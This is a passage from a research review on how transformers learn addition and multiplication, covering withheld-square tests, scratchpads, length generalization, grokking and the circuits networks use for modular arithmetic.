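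For GPT-2's direct answers, distance from the training sums is still a better explanation than missing pairs of tens digits. Missing pairs could explain why those answers were perfect when the square left out of training had side 10 but not when it had side 20. The square of side 10 around 50 + 50 removes no pair of tens digits from training, while a square of side 20 or more always removes at least one, because any 21 consecutive whole numbers include a full set of ten with the same tens digit. But sums with a missing pair make up 91% of the square at side 20 and only 42% at side 30, so if missing pairs were the cause, accuracy should have recovered at side 30. Instead, it kept falling.

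### Reciting steps or following an incomplete rule

Hu and colleagues take the triangles to mean that the models "mechanically recite the seen unit rules" and cannot extend them. There is a good argument for this. Training contains 96 of the 100 steps with an incoming carry, and the carry adds one to the total in all of them. Anyone who noticed this and knew that 4 + 4 = 8 could work out 4 + 4 + 1 without having seen it. GPT-2 apparently learned each combination of two digits and a carry as a separate fact.

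*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines pattern matching more exactly, as swapping input fragments that the training data show to be interchangeable. It calls the set of inputs these swaps can reach "coverage". Here 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 both make 8 when there is no carry, so a learner that treated them as interchangeable could get from 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 to 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. But training shows the two pairs behaving alike only when there is no carry, which is thin evidence for swapping them.

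The opposite reading can be argued from Hu and colleagues' own definition, which requires a rule-based reasoner to recite unit rules and applies only if training supplies whatever the rule needs. Hu and colleagues made sure of this for tokens, but column addition also needs the steps, and four of those were missing. A random 70% of the grid would almost certainly cover all 200 column facts. A person who learned addition from a table with four blank entries would fail on the same 180 sums, and we would blame the table.

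Theory also gives reasons to expect a model to succeed when its training covers every step a problem needs. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026), a mathematical analysis of learning from written steps, gives the example of a model trained only on single-digit multiplications, multiplications by 10 and additions. By writing out the steps, this model can multiply a one-digit number by a two-digit one, even though its training included no such problems.

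It may be unreasonable to expect a network to infer steps that are missing from its training data. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of binary cells changes over time under a fixed rule. In one version, the rule's table had eight entries, and training never directly checked the network's output for one of them. Under this rule, guessing an entry from the most similar ones always gives the wrong answer. Some networks still learned the hidden entry, but only when they had to predict several time steps in a row, because a mistake on that entry then caused errors in later predictions that training did check. Hu and colleagues' training set provides no such indirect check, since none of its sums includes the step 4 + 4 + 1. Their task was easier in one respect, though, because similar steps such as 3 + 5 + 1 point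 to the right answer.

Which of the two readings is right depends mostly on whether GPT-2 has one set of facts for all columns. If it needs a new set for each column, the number of facts grows with every extra digit, though far more slowly than a table of whole sums would. The success on 42 + 43 suggests that the columns share facts, but the probable failure on 52 + 53 suggests that they share only some of them.

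Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, tested more directly whether transformers share what they learn about a digit across columns, though without a scratchpad. They trained a 10.6-million-parameter transformer from random weights to add numbers of up to three digits and write the answer with its last digit first. In each run, they removed the digit 5 from one column of the training numbers, then tested sums with a 5 in that column. Accuracy was 94% when the missing digit was in the tens column, 85% for the hundreds and 66% for the units, compared with almost 100% when nothing was missing. This suggests that much, but not all, of what a transformer learns about a digit in one column carries over to another.

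By Hu and colleagues' definition, then, scratchpad-trained GPT-2 is closer to reasoning by rules than they acknowledge. It no longer depended on neighbouring sums, only on a small set of steps, some of them apparently tied to a column. Adding a few sums such as 147 + 248 to the training set would help to settle the matter, because they contain the missing step 4 + 4 + 1 but leave 47 + 48 itself out of training. If GPT-2 then solved the sums in the withheld square, its earlier failures would have been due only to the missing steps.

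### Scratchpads on longer problems

Facts missing from the training data cannot explain every failure with a scratchpad. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Google's LaMDA models on parity, the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the scratchpad, the model writes the running answer after each bit, so for 11011011 it writes 10010010. The procedure needs four facts, one for each combination of running answer and next bit, and all four appear constantly in the training data.

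The models were almost perfect on strings as long as those they had trained on, up to about 20 bits, but did poorly on longer ones. They failed in the same way on short programs that set and change true-or-false variables, and larger models did no better. Anil and colleagues therefore disputed the impression left by Nye and colleagues' modest gains on nine- and ten-digit sums.

On strings longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they had handled perfectly on short strings. Anil and colleagues infer that the models were attending to the wrong bits. To test whether unfamiliar distances were to blame, they padded the strings so that the bit needed at each step was always the same distance back. This reduced the errors, but many remained.

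Lee and colleagues' transformer failed in a similar way on addition. They trained it with a detailed scratchpad on numbers of up to three digits, then tested it on 8,465 + 3,541. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351 and added those correctly, column by column, to get 1,197. When the researchers supplied every intermediate step, ending in the correct digits 1, 2, 0, 0, 6, it still wrote the answer as 1,206. The transformer added digits and handled carries correctly, but it lacked the loop that moves along the number one column at a time and stops at the end.

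Anil and colleagues also got around the problem by giving the largest LaMDA model (128 billion parameters) a few short worked examples of the parity task in its prompt, phrased as coin-flipping puzzles. Without any fine-tuning, the model followed the same written template and did well on puzzles with up to 20 flips. Fine-tuning with such examples in the prompt improved parity results further, and the error rate per step then stayed roughly constant, as one would expect if the model followed the right procedure but made occasional mistakes. On the variable programs, though, adding examples to the prompt had no clear advantage over ordinary scratchpad fine-tuning.

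Later work has revised the finding that scratchpad training fails on longer problems. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports training small transformers from random weights on parity with a redesigned scratchpad. Most solved 50-bit strings perfectly once the training strings were long enough, though still shorter than 50 bits. The paper proposes that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program made of operations natural to a transformer can produce the required text. A badly chosen scratchpad can do harm. In the same experiments, models asked to find the most frequent item in a list did worse with a scratchpad than without one.

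*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses an "inductive scratchpad", which trains the model to work out each state from the one before. With it, models generalized from 30 bits to between 50 and 55. On addition, they generalized from 10 digits to 18 with one number format and from 4 to 26 with another.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) analysed which written procedures a transformer can be expected to extend to longer problems, which helps explain why the format matters so much. They identify two operations that break down at new lengths, copying text that contains repeats and finding the most recent of several recorded values. An ordinary scratchpad relies on both. Their remedy is to give each position its own label and to record a value only when it changes, along with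 its previous value. In their experiments, transformers trained from random weights did not extend ordinary scratchpads to longer parity problems, but did better with the new format. They also prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking position, written steps do not extend reliable length generalization beyond a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Addition belongs to that class, so the theorem does not rule out a scratchpad that adds numbers of any length.

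Writing out the steps doesn't automatically help a newer model either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared versions of Olmo-3-7B from three successive training stages on sums of two, four and six digits. Only the final version, which was also trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, gained significantly from writing its steps, by 6.2 percentage points. Dalton then gave each version steps written by the others. All three did better with the final version's steps than with those of the earlier versions, and they did about equally well when given the same steps. The last stage of training had therefore improved the steps the model wrote more than its ability to use them.

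## Training on multiplication and matching fragments of past calculations

Multiplication is a harder test of written steps than addition because the number of steps grows faster with the length of the numbers. Adding two five-digit numbers takes five column steps, while multiplying them by the school method takes 25 one-digit products, most of them with carries, and then adding five rows. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, report that GPT-4, a 2023 model, got all 100 five-digit sums right but only 5 of 100 five-digit products.

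A year before Hu and colleagues published the withheld-square test, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiplication to argue for much the same conclusion in *Faith and Fate*. They proposed that transformers match pieces of a calculation to pieces they met in training, and that small errors accumulate until the models can't solve long problems. They found similar results on logic puzzles and on a problem of choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest total, but spent most of their budget on multiplication.

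### The computation graph of 7 × 49

To say what a "piece of a calculation" is, Dziri and colleagues draw each problem as a computation graph. Every node is a value that appears during the calculation, and arrows run to it from the values that produced it. The allowed operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying the rest, and joining digits together. With these, 7 × 49 has eleven nodes:

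| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 4, 9 | The digits of the problem |
| 1 | 63, 28 | 7 × 9 and 7 × 4 |
| 2 | 3, 6 | The last digit of 63, and its carry |
| 3 | 34 | 28 + 6 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | The last digit of 34, and its carry |
| 5 | 343 | The digits 3, 4 and 3 joined |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input, and the graph's *depth* is its highest layer, here 5. Depth measures how many operations must happen one after another. *Width* is meant to measure how many values a solver must hold at once. Dziri and colleagues take each node's shortest distance from an input and define width as the most common of these distances. Since that is a distance rather than a count, they presumably mean the number of nodes that share it, which is three for 7 × 49. They also divide the number of nodes by the depth (11/5 = 2.2 here), and accuracy fell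 as this ratio rose.

### The digits that are easy to guess

A model can get parts of a product right without working through the graph. In 47 × 38, the product must end in 6 because the last digits multiply to 56. The first digits, 4 and 3, put the product between 40 × 30 = 1,200 and 49 × 39 = 1,911, so it must start with 1. The middle digits of the product can't be worked out from either pair alone.

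Dziri and colleagues measure this with *relative information gain*. If H(Y) is the entropy of an output digit Y, meaning how uncertain it is before one sees the problem, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after seeing some input digits X, then

relative information gain = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

The gain is 0 if X gives no help and 1 if X settles the answer. For products of two five-digit numbers, the two last digits have a gain of 1 for the last digit of the product, and the two first digits have a gain of 0.79 for its first digit. One digit further in, the gains drop to 0.10 and 0.09. GPT-4's errors fitted this pattern, since it often got the first and last digits right when the product as a whole was wrong.

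Dziri and colleagues treat both patterns as shortcuts that give a false impression of reasoning. That seems fair for the first digit, which a model can estimate from the rough size of the inputs. But the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the inputs, however long they are, and the school method computes it from those digits alone. A model that gets the last digit right may have learned a correct part of that method.

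### Training GPT-3 on every small multiplication

To test whether the weak results came from too little training on multiplication, Dziri and colleagues generated every problem from one digit by one digit up to three by three and four by two, about 1.8 million in all. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80% of them in the direct answer format and kept the rest for validation and testing. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones.

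They also fine-tuned GPT-3 with scratchpads that spelled out each digit product and carry in words. A scratchpad takes about 250 tokens, compared with 20 for a direct answer, and this training only went up to three digits by two, about 98,000 problems in all. The model was again near-perfect inside the training range and failed outside it. Splitting the problems by depth or width instead of by number of digits made no difference.

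Success inside the training range is weak evidence that the model learned a rule, as it is on any random split. The failure outside the range resembles what Anil and colleagues found with parity and Lee and colleagues found with addition. A four-digit problem uses the same single-digit products as a three-digit one, but the model has to repeat the steps more times than it did in training.

Tokenization doesn't explain the failure. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, from random weights with one token per digit, on 90 million problems of up to four by four digits. It still could not do three-by-three problems, which were within its training range. Training on every problem at larger sizes was too expensive. They estimated that fine-tuning GPT-3 on all problems up to five by five digits would have cost $12 million with direct answers and $700 million with scratchpads.

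They then tried to induce grokking, the late jump in test accuracy that small networks show on modular addition. They continued direct-answer training for 420,000 steps (60 passes through the data, $50,000) and scratchpad training for 30,000 steps (40 passes, $40,000). Neither run improved accuracy on larger problems.

This null result is weaker evidence than it seems. In modular addition, the jump in accuracy happens on held-out sums from the same range as the training sums. GPT-3 already handled held-out problems of the trained sizes, so there was no such jump left to observe. Dziri and colleagues hoped for length generalization, which grokking in the usual sense does not imply.

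### Counting familiar fragments

The argument for fragment matching rests on counting repeated fragments of calculations. Dziri and colleagues define the full computation of a node as the node together with everything that fed into it. The full computation of 34 in 7 × 49 contains the digits 7, 4 and 9, the products 63 and 28, and the carried 6. The same fragment occurs in 7 × 149 and 7 × 249, so training on those problems already covers most of the steps in 7 × 49.

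Dziri and colleagues counted how often such fragments appear in the training data and compared test problems the model got right with ones it got wrong. At the same depth, fragments from the correct answers were significantly more common in training. For deep fragments, both counts approached zero because no test problem was in the training set. The researchers describe the correlation as high and suggest that matching fragments, rather than general reasoning, may explain the correct answers.

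Such a correlation could have other causes. Problems with small or repeated digits and many zeros are easier for anyone, and their fragments are likely to be common. A solver that followed the right procedure but made occasional mistakes would also do better on these problems.

Part of the gap may also come from the counting method itself. According to the formal definition, Dziri and colleagues take the fragments from the calculation the model wrote, not from the correct one. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 64, neither that step nor anything computed from it can match the training data, which contain only correct calculations. Fragments from wrong answers would then appear less often in the training data, regardless of what the model had learned.

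Hu and colleagues' withheld-square test avoids these problems because it changes the training data instead of only counting what the data contain. The equivalent here would be to delete every training problem that contains a chosen fragment, retrain, and see whether accuracy fell only on test problems that need that fragment. Dziri and colleagues did not do this, so their count gives reason to suspect matching but does not demonstrate it.

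Dziri and colleagues' analysis of errors can also be read in two ways. They call a node a *local error* if the model computed it wrongly from correct inputs, and a *propagation error* if the model computed it correctly from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common. They conclude that models have memorised single steps but cannot put them together, but a pupil who makes one slip early and does the remaining steps correctly would produce the same pattern.

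A third type of error, the *restoration error*, is better evidence for memory. In this type, the model gets a correct value from an incorrect computation. Of its correct answers to four-by-two-digit problems, a size outside the scratchpad training, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the written steps. These answers can't have depended entirely on the steps, and Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model remembered the products from pre-training.

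### How errors compound, and when they don't

The other half of *Faith and Fate* is a mathematical argument that transformers will fail on long problems even if they usually get single steps right. The formula is the same as for a rule-follower that makes occasional slips. If each of n steps fails independently with probability e, accuracy is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, accuracy falls below one half at 69 steps. Dziri and colleagues apply this to long multiplication by treating an m-by-n-digit problem as n m-by-1-digit problems whose results are added. Even if the addition is perfect, a model that gets some m-by-1 problems wrong will almost surely fail once n is large enough.

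The formula assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate as the problem grows, and are never corrected. It also assumes that a wrong intermediate value leads to a wrong answer, though Dziri and colleagues allow for a small chance that it doesn't, as when the next step multiplies the value by zero.

The argument isn't specific to transformers, as they acknowledge, or to solvers that work by cases, so it can't show that a model lacks the rule. It also implies that a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length a solver can handle. Cutting e from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free calculation falls to half from 69 to 693.

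Correction changes the picture more radically. Suppose that after a wrong step the model gets back on track with probability c at each later step. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

and over a long run this settles at c/(c + e) instead of zero. With e at 1% and c at 9%, accuracy levels off at 90%. Dziri and colleagues derive a bound with this same limit, but assume that c is far smaller than e, on the grounds that a model would recover only by luck. That is reasonable for a model that never looks back, and wrong for one that checks its work.

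Experiments have found results both better and worse than the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth even the best, Qwen3-32B, was right in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, accuracy would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

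The error rate rose, partly because the models reacted to their own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, later turns got worse even though the task had not changed. Planted errors did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason in text before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5, also a reasoning model, added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline, since success can be well above or below it when models recover from errors or when errors depend on one another.

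Checking from outside the model can go much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. They asked for each move separately and repeatedly, and accepted a move only when it was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the correct move wins with probability

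1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 99% and k at 4, this leaves about one error in 96 million moves, so a run of a million moves would succeed about 99% of the time. Their system completed the puzzle without an error. Because the software around the model supplied the loop and the error correction, the result reveals little about what the model had learned, but it shows that a long calculation can succeed even with a fixed error rate.

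### Learning to multiply without writing the steps

General-purpose models now score far higher than they did in 2023. In June 2026, an informal check, *LLM Mental Math*, found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025. But those two numbers are so well known that their product may well be on the web, and a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Small networks trained on known data are more informative.

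Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a way to keep the benefit of a scratchpad without having the model write one. They first fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write out the partial products. For 12 × 34 these are 48 and 360, which add up to 408. They then deleted the steps from the training examples, starting from the beginning and removing eight tokens per pass through the data. By the end the examples contained only the problem and the answer, so the network had to do the intermediate work internally. They used 808,000 training problems for each problem size, with one token per digit and the last digit first.

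| How GPT-2 learned | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

(An earlier and more complicated method, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), had raised a larger GPT-2 from 2% to 96% on five-by-five problems.)

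These figures are hard to explain by the model's use of similar training examples. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁷ products of two nine-digit numbers, and the training set contains about one in a trillion of them. On a grid of all the problems, the nearest training example to a test problem would typically be hundreds of thousands of steps away. Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 failed at sums that were only eleven steps or less from a training example. But each pair of digits occurs thousands of times in each pair of positions, so GPT-2 could have learned a separate set of digit facts for every position. This would amount to a rule for nine-digit numbers only.

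Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single problem size, so they did not test whether the skill extends to other lengths. GPT-2 could not internalize all the steps for 11-by-11-digit multiplication, and of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. Their work contradicts the idea that transformers can't compose many steps, but it does not overturn Dziri and colleagues' finding that they fail on longer problems.

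### Why ordinary training gets stuck

The finished models in the first and last rows of that table do the same job in the same format, so the contrast between them needs explaining. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in a much smaller transformer, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. They trained it from random weights on 80,800 four-by-four-digit problems. It reached 100% accuracy when trained with steps that were gradually removed. When trained on direct answers, it got under 1% of products right, and a 12-layer version did no better.

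The failing network still got about 81% of individual digits right. Its errors were concentrated in the middle of the product. If they had been independent and evenly spread over the eight digits, 19% of the products would have been correct by the compounding formula. The network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third lowest, and never the other four. Qiu and colleagues saw a milder version of this order when they trained a one-layer transformer to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit, where it also learned the outermost digits first.

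The middle digits are hard because they depend on the most products. In 12 × 34, the units column is just 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1, and the hundreds column is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. With four-digit numbers, the fourth column from the right is the sum of four products and a carry that depends on six more. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency, since the network has to combine digits from many positions at once.

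They found that the successful network did so in two stages. Attention heads in its first layer each picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer then collected the products needed for the current column. A linear probe could read the column's running total, including the carry, much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one. In the successful network, changing an input digit also affected the middle digits of the answer in ways that the failing network had missed.

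If the missing running total is the problem, teaching it directly should help. Bai and colleagues added a second training target that required two of the attention heads to predict the running total at each answer digit. The same two-layer network then learned to multiply two four-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, without any written steps in its training data.

So the network was capable of representing the calculation, but training on answers alone did not teach it to do so. This weakens Dziri and colleagues' suggestion that the failures reflect inherent limits of transformers, at least for problems of a fixed size. Training on answers alone can also succeed under better conditions. Deng and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 90% on five-by-five problems, and a version of GPT-2 that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mix of shorter and longer ones.

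### Multiplication on a grid

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that long-range dependency is inherent to multiplication. Each step of long multiplication on paper involves only a few neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the long-range dependency appears because researchers write the problem as a single line of text and use a network with a fixed number of layers to solve it.

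Wei instead lays out two binary numbers as a grid, where each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. The values move diagonally, one cell per step, into the first column, where they add up and pass carries along. Every update depends only on adjacent cells. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four cells hold a 1. The totals from the lowest place up are 1, 2 and 1, and after carrying they become 1001, or 9.

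A network with 321 parameters learned this update rule from numbers of two to six bits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length, without an error in Wei's samples. Small transformers given the same grid learned to predict single updates perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat them on grids larger than those in training. Wei attributes this failure to attention spreading over more cells as the grid grows, so that the pattern learned on small grids no longer fits.

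The result shows that a network can learn a rule for multiplication from short examples and apply it almost without limit, but the network had a great deal of help. The grid already contains the digit products in the right places, training showed the network the correct next state at each step, and an outside program rounded the values and ran the loop. Information still has to travel the length of the number, but it does so in thousands of short moves. Wei is right that the difficulty depends on the layout, but a language model receives its problems as text and would have to build the layout itself.

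*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads text with a fixed-size memory, learned to multiply using written steps and an external tool. It was trained on problems whose first number had up to 20 digits, and it stayed accurate when that number had up to 1,000 digits. Transformers trained on the same worked solutions generally could not handle numbers as long.

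## What trained networks compute when they add

Researchers can learn more about how a network adds by reading its internal values as it runs and altering them to see how the answer changes. They have done this most completely in tiny transformers trained on modular addition.

### Adding by turning a dial

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer from random weights to add numbers modulo 113. Each number was a single token, so the network started with no information that 48 comes after 47. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is the grokking that Dziri and colleagues later tried and failed to produce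 in multiplication.

By the end, the network was adding angles. Picture the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly round a dial. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w is the angle of one step, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. To add a and b, it combines these values:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

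cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which here happens only when c is the right answer. The network needs no extra step to wrap around at 113, because a rotation returns to its starting point after a full turn.

A clock face gives a small example, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, use to introduce the method. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. One hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same position as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 scores 1, but 12 and 2 both score 0.87, so the lead is narrow. Adding the scores from a second dial, on which one hour is 150°, widens it:

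| Candidate answer | Score with 30° steps | Score with 150° steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Nanda and colleagues' network used five dials, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places out of 113. On a single dial with steps of one place, the right answer would score less than 0.002 higher than its neighbours. If the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

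There is strong evidence that the network uses this method. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing those five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in design lead to a different method. The dial formulas require the network to multiply values that come from a by values that come from b, which attention makes possible. In transformers whose attention they had fixed in advance, the network instead took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Midpoints of pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by locating the line. They call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices, and the original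 method the Clock. Under the Pizza algorithm, the score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs of numbers are opposite each other. It got 32.8% of pairs right with only one circle left and 91.4% with three.

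Other networks used neither method, or ran several imperfect copies of one method in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the variants share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the account to modular multiplication, where earlier analyses had found a complicated mix of frequencies. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents. The apparent complexity had come from the researchers' choice of coordinates, which is a reason for caution when a mechanism in a larger model looks messy.

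### Withholding a square from the same networks

All these networks learned from random splits. Hu and colleagues used Zhong and colleagues' settings, with addition modulo 59, and changed only which pairs they withheld. They removed every pair of numbers from 21 to 37, a square of side 16 centred on 29 + 29. This left 92% of the grid for training, more than the random 80% from which the same kind of network learns to answer every pair correctly. In the five networks they trained, accuracy on the withheld pairs rose after the networks had fitted the training pairs, as in grokking, but it stayed well below training accuracy, and the networks still failed on parts of the square. Hu and colleagues conclude that learning a systematic algorithm may itself depend on seeing similar cases.

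A network that followed the Clock formula exactly could not have a hole in its accuracy, because the formula gives the right answer the same score for every pair. Under the Pizza formula, the score depends on the difference between the two numbers, but 29 + 29 has the same difference as 5 + 5, which was in training, so the right answers to both would get the same score. These networks were therefore doing something else inside the square. Hu and colleagues report only accuracy for these runs, so it is unclear whether the circles never formed or whether the steps after them worked only for combinations seen in training.

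The first explanation seems somewhat more likely. Numbers next to each other on one of these circles are usually not close in size. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed, neighbours on the three main circles differed by 7, 20 and 4. On such circles, every number from 21 to 37 is within three places of a number outside that range, so the withheld pairs would be scattered among training pairs instead of forming a block. A network that arranged numbers this way should have filled the gaps easily.

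The course of training helps to explain why a network might need nearby data to learn a real algorithm. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training pairs, then gradually develops the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a penalty that keeps pushing the weights towards zero, removes the memorised part, and test accuracy jumps only at this stage. Without such a penalty, the networks did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly describes the network as a mixture of circuits that generalise and circuits that memorise.

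Under a random split, a solution that fails on the missing pairs has to be wrong at thousands of scattered points surrounded by correct answers. That takes many specific adjustments to the weights, which the penalty on large weights discourages. When the missing pairs form a block, a solution that is wrong throughout the block may need no larger weights than one that is right. This is a conjecture, but it fits both the success on random splits and the failure on missing blocks.

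If it is correct, a network that groks on a random split learns a method that works for any pair in its range, though it would not have found that method if a block of pairs had been missing from its training data. Such a network would count as case-based under Hu and colleagues' definition, because retraining it without similar examples ruins its accuracy. That label describes how the network learns, but it is misleading about the trained network, which applies a general method.

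Changing the architecture might make the method a network learns less dependent on the training data. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes restrictions that leave a network few solutions other than circles, with the aim of skipping the memorising phase. Its experiments train on a random 30% of pairs, so they don't show whether such a network would generalise to a withheld square of pairs. Dong and colleagues' FANformer, which has periodic functions built in, did generalise to one.

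### Which digits come right first

Modular addition of single-token numbers involves no digits and no carrying. *Shattered Compositionality* studies transformers as they learn ordinary addition with one token per digit. The main model, with 10.6 million parameters, trained from random weights on a million sums of four numbers from 0 to 999. In one version it wrote answers in the usual order, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and in another it wrote them backwards, as in 0471.

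Whether they wrote the sum forwards or backwards, the models got the thousands digit right first and the units digit last. Writing backwards took longer to learn, even though it should make carrying easier. The same order appeared when models added two numbers instead of four, in models of up to 100 million parameters, and when the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a pretrained model. But in a variant that lets every position use information from all the text so far, the units digit eventually overtook the tens, and when models were trained to multiply a long number by a single digit, they learned the product from both ends at once.

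According to the study, networks learn the easiest statistical signals first. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the total is likely to be larger, so a single leading digit gives information about the thousands digit. A single units digit gives no information about the last digit of the total, because the other three units digits are random and make every result equally likely. It becomes informative once the carry is known. When adding two numbers, for instance, if one ends in 7 and the units column produces no carry, the last digit of the answer must be 7, 8 or 9. A network that has learned something about carries from the higher digits can therefore use it to learn the lower ones.

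To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the backwards training answers with a random digit. The model writes that digit last, so it can't use it to work out the others. Even so, its accuracy on the three lower digits never rose above chance. The random digits might have disrupted training, so in another run the researchers kept the correct answers but left errors in the thousands digit out of the training signal. The model again learned none of the lower digits.

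The model's errors also shrank as training went on, and they formed a bell curve around the correct total. The axis of the error plot extends 800 either side of the correct total after one to two thousand training steps, 100 after about 10,000 steps, and only 20 after about 60,000. Early in training, then, the model behaved as if it were estimating the total and gradually improving the estimate.

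In a blog post, Yiqiao Zhong, who co-wrote the study (and is not the Zhong of *The Clock and the Pizza*), concludes that transformers are not rule learners unless they are given carefully designed reasoning data. But a model may learn to estimate first and still end up with an exact method, and the finished models did well on unusual sums. When adding two numbers, they got 99.99% right if every column produced a carry and 98.03% right if the total was within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. With four numbers, both figures were about 95%. The study measures outputs and does not identify the circuits that produce them.

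### Wrong answers learned by heart

A network that has learned to add can also memorise particular answers, and it may use the same mechanism for both. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, with 5% of the answers made wrong. Every digit in each wrong answer differed from the correct one, so the network could fit those examples only by memorising them.

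The network learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data, whereas in grokking memorisation comes first. The training data gave 7143 for 3012 + 2473, but early in training the network answered 5485, the correct sum, which it had never seen for that problem. By step 4,000 it gave the true answer to nearly all the corrupted examples. It started to reproduce the wrong answers only after about step 5,000, and by the end it gave almost all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

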